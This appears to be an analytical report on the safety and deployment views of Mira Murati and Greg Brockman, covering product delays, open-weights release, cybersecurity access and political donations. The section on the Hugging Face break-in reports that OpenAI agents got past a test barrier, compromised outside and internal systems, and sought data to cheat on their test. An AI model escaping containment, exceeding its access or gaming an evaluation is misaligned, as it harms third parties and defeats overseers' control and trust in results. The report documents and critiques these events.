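Murati's role in the timing of OpenAI's 2024 releases is known mainly from press reports. In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that she had repeatedly delayed products, including search and voice features, because she thought they were not ready. It also reported that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, to get ahead of Google's developer conference in May, and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days to test it in time. Murati presented GPT-4o at its launch, but it is unclear whether she set the date, resisted it or accepted it. The trial testimony that reporters described concerns 2022 and 2023.

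If the Journal is right, the delays are evidence that Murati would hold up a product she thought was unfinished, though that is a judgement about quality as much as safety. GPT-4o counts against her more directly, because the safety teams were part of her organisation. She had argued for doing safety work alongside capability work, but many of the people doing it under her left in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, left in May, and Fortune (2024) described a "massive exodus" of other safety specialists after them.

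### Thinking Machines Lab

After leaving OpenAI, Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, where she is chief executive. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* that Murati argued the AI industry has too few structural checks. She told Chang that governance "should not hinge on one person", since even well-intentioned people misjudge the consequences of a decision. Her view is understandable after the GPT-4 Turbo episode. Her preferred remedy has changed since 2023, and she now puts more weight on giving people the tools and information to judge AI for themselves, so that they don't need an authority's "stamp of approval". Her company is also working on models that take in speech and video continuously, so that people can interrupt and steer them.

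Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with open weights, in July 2026, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*. Open weights are the model's learned numbers, published so that anyone can download, run and alter it. They make gradual deployment harder, because a developer can restrict a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published on 31 July, accepts that such a release is irreversible and rejects releasing weights "indiscriminately". The company proposes to widen access in stages, for instance by starting with a monitored service, and to choose at each stage the most open option that the evidence supports. For Inkling, it ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained the model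 to find the worst it could do. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Comparison with existing open models is a reasonable test for a model behind the frontier, but it gives little guidance for the first open model that is more dangerous than the rest. The company calls its method for removing dangerous abilities from such models an open research question.

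## Greg Brockman's views on safety and deployment

Brockman has said since 2015 that advanced AI should benefit everyone, not only the company that builds it. He first tried to achieve this safely through open research, then by releasing products in steps, and he now puts much of his effort into cybersecurity. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the hardest test of his present position, because OpenAI's own agents did the kind of damage he wants AI to prevent.

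### From open research to gradual release

Brockman and Sutskever wrote the December 2015 announcement of OpenAI. They argued that a nonprofit could develop AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and they expected its researchers to publish their work and share any patents. They also warned that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it badly. In the announcement, safety depended mainly on who built the technology and how widely they shared it. They did not explain how OpenAI, which had no models yet, would test or release a dangerous one.

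In June 2018, Brockman testified to the House science committee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He described how fast the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing, and urged the government to measure progress. Two months earlier, OpenAI had qualified its promise of openness, writing in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published.

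Brockman argued for gradual release in a TED talk in April 2023. He described the alternative as building in secret, settling the safety questions alone and then releasing a finished system in the hope of having got it right. He said he did not know how to carry out such a plan and found it terrifying. He preferred to let "reality hit you in the face" while the models were still weak. His example was GPT-3. OpenAI had feared people would use it for political misinformation, but the most common abuse was Viagra spam. This is decent evidence that developers are bad at predicting misuse, but OpenAI could as easily underestimate the next risk.

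In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned and said that safety at OpenAI had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). In a joint reply on X, Brockman and Altman defended OpenAI's work on measuring catastrophic risks, called for "harmony of safety and capabilities", and accepted that meeting the company's safety standard might delay releases. They did not address Leike's more concrete complaint that his team had struggled to get computing power.

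Brockman still held in 2026 that no single group should develop AI behind closed doors. That spring, Kantrowitz asked him in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* whether the reward was worth the risk. Brockman said it was, but thought the question was too coarse. He said one way to make AI safe is to have a single developer build it without competition and release it when it is ready. He prefers what OpenAI calls resilience, in which many developers build AI and society builds protections around it. He compared this to electricity, which is dangerous but comes with safety standards, inspectors and regulation. The comparison works best for accidents that stay local. Inspectors had decades to learn from electrical fires, and Brockman thinks AI is now moving much faster.

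The way OpenAI shares its work has changed more than Brockman tends to admit. In 2015 the company promised to publish its research, but today it sells access to models whose design it keeps secret. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had "innovated so much on corporate structure" around a mission that is "invariant". A mission stated that broadly is compatible with almost any structure, so its survival is little evidence that the company has kept its early promises.

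### ChatGPT as a rehearsal

Brockman gave his fullest recent account of safety and deployment in the Stratechery interview, recorded shortly before OpenAI announced Astra. He said OpenAI released ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5 in November 2022 partly so that its systems for serving a language model to the public would be "battle-tested" before it released GPT-4. GPT-4 had finished training around August, and staff saw immediately that it would be important. OpenAI released it in March 2023, after a delay that Brockman put at six months.

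He had expected modest demand. OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to try the chatbot before its release. After the release, so many people tried to use it that even the login system became a bottleneck.

This adds a practical motive to his argument at TED. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent the six months making GPT-4 safer, whereas Brockman talked to Stratechery about servers. Both can be true, since the delay left time for both kinds of work. But the episode also shows a weakness in gradual release, which is that a step meant to be small can turn out to be very large. OpenAI planned a "low-key research preview" that became one of the most popular products in the industry's history.

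### Permanent human control

Brockman told Stratechery that people must keep judgment, oversight and control over AI "forever". He argued on moral more than technical grounds, saying that people are valuable because they have feelings and because they matter, not just because they can do tasks. On that view, people should make the decisions even if a machine does every task better. He also stressed that the people who run a company are accountable for what happens there, however much of the work AI does. He had made much the same point to Kantrowitz, saying that if an agent spoils a website, the person who used it is at fault.

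Brockman does not think the person accountable for a piece of work has to understand every step of it. When OpenAI was designing its Jalapeño chip, its engineers used a model to improve the design. With about a month left, they let the model make more changes instead of stopping to study the ones it had made, and read the changes afterwards. Brockman defends this because OpenAI had written the design so that software could verify it. That seems right for a chip, where engineers can define a correct result exactly. Most work can't be checked this way, but a company in a hurry will still be tempted to skip reading the model's changes.

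Brockman said that some of the written guidance OpenAI had prepared for earlier models now made Astra perform worse, and he compared that guidance to training wheels. The interviewer pressed him on whether models would end up uncontrollable if developers kept dropping rules because the models did better without them. Brockman replied that OpenAI was raising its standards and could see how to achieve "monitorability", meaning that people can follow what a model is doing and catch it when it misbehaves.

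Brockman said developers should build firm controls and also expect some of their scaffolding to become a hindrance. He did not say how to distinguish the controls they need from the scaffolding that gets in the way. OpenAI can drop advice on how to write code without losing any control, but removing limits on which systems a model may reach would be unsafe.

### Safety as the bottleneck

In the interview, Brockman said that safety, security and alignment are "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". He said OpenAI sets standards for each and wants them to advance together with capability. In 2024 he and Altman had accepted that safety might delay a release, but by 2026 he expected it to limit how fast OpenAI could develop models. He also thought the stakes had risen. In the spring he had put himself "70-80%" of the way to saying that AGI existed, and by September he spoke of being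 "into the AGI era".

If Brockman means what he says, OpenAI should slow down when a model falls short of a standard. It did so in August, but only after the Hugging Face break-in. Brockman called Astra OpenAI's most aligned model yet and said much of its computing power went into safety and alignment. He did not specify the share or describe the standards, so an outsider cannot check either statement from the interview.

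### Early access for defenders

Brockman believes in wide access to AI models, and he thinks it is mostly a mistake for developers to withhold models that can find weaknesses in software. Security is the strongest case for restriction, and many people would conclude that a developer should keep such a model to itself, because it can help an intruder exploit those weaknesses as well as help an owner fix them.

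Brockman assumes that attackers will eventually get similar abilities. He calls the period before then "The Defender's Window", when the leading laboratories can give defenders a head start. Defenders need it because they move slowly. An attacker can use a new tool immediately, while a company's security staff must persuade executives first and keep the business running. He argues that if laboratories restrict access to their models, an instinct he described as a "bear hug", most defenders will spend that period waiting. He also objects to a few laboratories keeping such power permanently.

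Brockman's position allows OpenAI to widen access in stages. The company runs a trusted-access programme for selected defenders, and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday* that Brockman was expected to announce wider access for critical infrastructure. On 21 October, OpenAI made the same case to governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which proposes security requirements for AI developers alongside better tools for defenders.

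Brockman wants every company to treat the problem as a "proactive incident" and respond before anyone attacks. He said OpenAI did this by moving 25% of its production engineers to work on its own security. They used Astra to look for weaknesses in the company's code and running systems, and then to help fix them. He did not say how long the engineers stayed on that work. On 2 November OpenAI announced plans for another such effort, with researchers from the security firm Cathedral testing its defences.

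### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and by its account nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents were looking for data that would help them cheat on the test.

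Brockman discussed the incident with journalists in New York that week. He called it "indicative of just the moment that we're in" and suggested that models had become good at so many things that developers could lose track of how good a model was at any one of them. He said OpenAI was taking the matter "very seriously" and examining its whole process. He also spoke of the benefits, saying he hoped for a world in which defenders could use ten times as much computing power for security as anyone else.

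The remarks make the break-in sound like a problem common to the industry, but it happened in a test that OpenAI designed and ran. Some observers suspected the company of staging it as an advertisement. Forlini found no evidence of this and cited reports that the incident had alarmed OpenAI's safety teams. But OpenAI made the suspicion more understandable by ending its post about the incident with an invitation to apply for access to its models.

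Hugging Face's choice of model during the attack supports Brockman's argument fairly well. The company first tried to defend itself with an American model, but the model's strict safeguards made it useless for the job. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The American model's restrictions had delayed its defense. When a journalist asked whether Hugging Face's reliance on a Chinese model was worrying, Brockman did not answer directly and repeated that defenders need good tools.

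The interviewer for Stratechery raised a harder objection in September. OpenAI had been talking about models with strong hacking skills since February, when it described its trusted-access programme. The interviewer asked why, if OpenAI had seen such models coming, it had not used its own to test the barriers around its experiments, when it could have used them for defence before anyone else.

Brockman gave several answers:

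- OpenAI had put a barrier around the test, and the models found creative ways past it.
- The wider field had reacted to such models by restricting access, which lost time for defenders.
- Earlier models were much weaker, so an earlier search for flaws would have achieved much less. He conceded that "a couple of months ago could have also been the time".
- Early in 2026, OpenAI had assigned some of its best engineers to build a far more secure test environment from scratch.
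- OpenAI had since changed how its teams work together and raised its standards.

These answers explain OpenAI's later conduct better than its earlier failure. The complaint was that OpenAI had not properly tested the barrier, which nobody doubted existed. The point about restricted access does not apply to OpenAI, which always had access to its own models. Brockman's best argument is that earlier models would have found less. But the models in the July test were strong enough to get out, so under closer supervision they could probably have helped find the way out beforehand.

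Brockman also did not say whether the July test used the new test environment. If it did, the best design OpenAI could produce had failed; if not, OpenAI ran a dangerous test when a safer environment was ready or nearly ready. His reply mostly fails as a defence of what OpenAI did before July, though he was right to concede that the company could have acted sooner, and the transfer of engineers suggests that he took the lesson seriously.

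The break-in also weakens the older argument for gradual release. At TED, Brockman argued that society should encounter each model while it was still weak. But these models broke into Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI, with their safeguards turned down. Releasing products in small steps does not contain a model that causes harm in the laboratory, and giving defenders early access is of limited use if the laboratory cannot contain the model in the meantime.

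### Cybersecurity products and the November dispute

In November The Information reported that Brockman was pushing OpenAI towards cybersecurity and into a "showdown" over AI safety. OpenAI's public actions confirm the push. It courted security executives in September and published its policy proposals in October, and Rajic, its new head of sales, came from a cybersecurity company.

The dispute is harder to confirm. It is unclear who opposes Brockman, which products they object to, or whether anyone has delayed or changed a release as a result. There was certainly tension over the break-in itself. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff who had been involved in the investigation, and that three former employees had published a letter in response. Nothing confirmed so far connects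 Brockman with the dismissals.

Brockman has a conflict of interest. He believes that wider access makes the world safer, and he also runs the business that sells that access. When he argues for releasing a model to defenders, he has both a safety reason and a financial reason to do so. His judgement would be easier to trust if he could point to a profitable security product he had held back.

### Political donations

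Before 2025, Brockman's largest federal political contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. He and his wife, Anna, then gave $25 million to each of two super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

One was MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. News reports, including Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026), often describe the gift as Brockman's alone, but filings cited by The Independent show that Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million on the same day in September 2025. Forlini dated the gift to January 2026, the month the press reported it.

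The other was Leading the Future, which backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans on 12 September 2025. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had together given $25 million in August. These four donors supplied nearly all of the $50.3 million the group raised that year.

In 2025, Leading the Future and an affiliated advocacy group ran a $10 million campaign for federal rules that would override state AI laws, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future later spent millions against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and then endorsed the act. Transformer noted that this change in position followed a similar one in OpenAI's policy.

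In a December 2025 post on X explaining the donations, Brockman wrote that the United States "must work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" to develop AI responsibly and stay competitive (quoted in Business Insider, 2026). This reason is too general to explain why he chose these two groups. Forlini reported that many people saw the MAGA Inc. gift as an attempt to win Trump's favour. OpenAI has an obvious interest in doing so because it needs federal goodwill for its data centres and model releases, but this does not prove that Brockman donated for that reason.

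OpenAI's staff objected, and some saw the gift to Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. On 1 June 2026, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company. But Transformer reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had advised on setting up Leading the Future, and that the director of its advocacy affiliate had named OpenAI as one of his funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money, and the filing lists no contribution from it.

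Leading the Future had said the couple would give another $25 million in early 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows no second gift from them by 31 March, although Andreessen and Horowitz had doubled theirs. Ten days after OpenAI's June statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public did not learn of this until The New York Times reported it at the end of September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Lovely (2026) attributed the decision to pressure from staff in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

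Brockman had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. But he told his colleagues that he was stopping because of the trouble it caused at OpenAI, so the decision is weak evidence that he changed his mind about regulation. His comments to Kantrowitz about inspectors and safety standards suggest that he accepts regulation in principle. The $25 million went to a group that was then trying to stop states from writing their own regulations, and he has not publicly explained how he reconciles this with those comments.

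### Brockman's stake and journal

At the Musk trial, Musk's lawyers argued that money explained Brockman's conduct. Brockman owns a stake in OpenAI worth billions of dollars, and the lawyers showed entries from his private 2017 journal in which he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI responded that Musk's side had taken the entries out of context, and that Brockman wrote them while the founders were negotiating the company's structure and Musk wanted control of it.

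The journal is fair evidence that Brockman thought about getting rich while OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. It is much weaker evidence that he is insincere about safety, since he ran a reading group on the subject at Stripe before OpenAI existed. His stake matters more for the future, because a long delay to a major release would now cost him personally.
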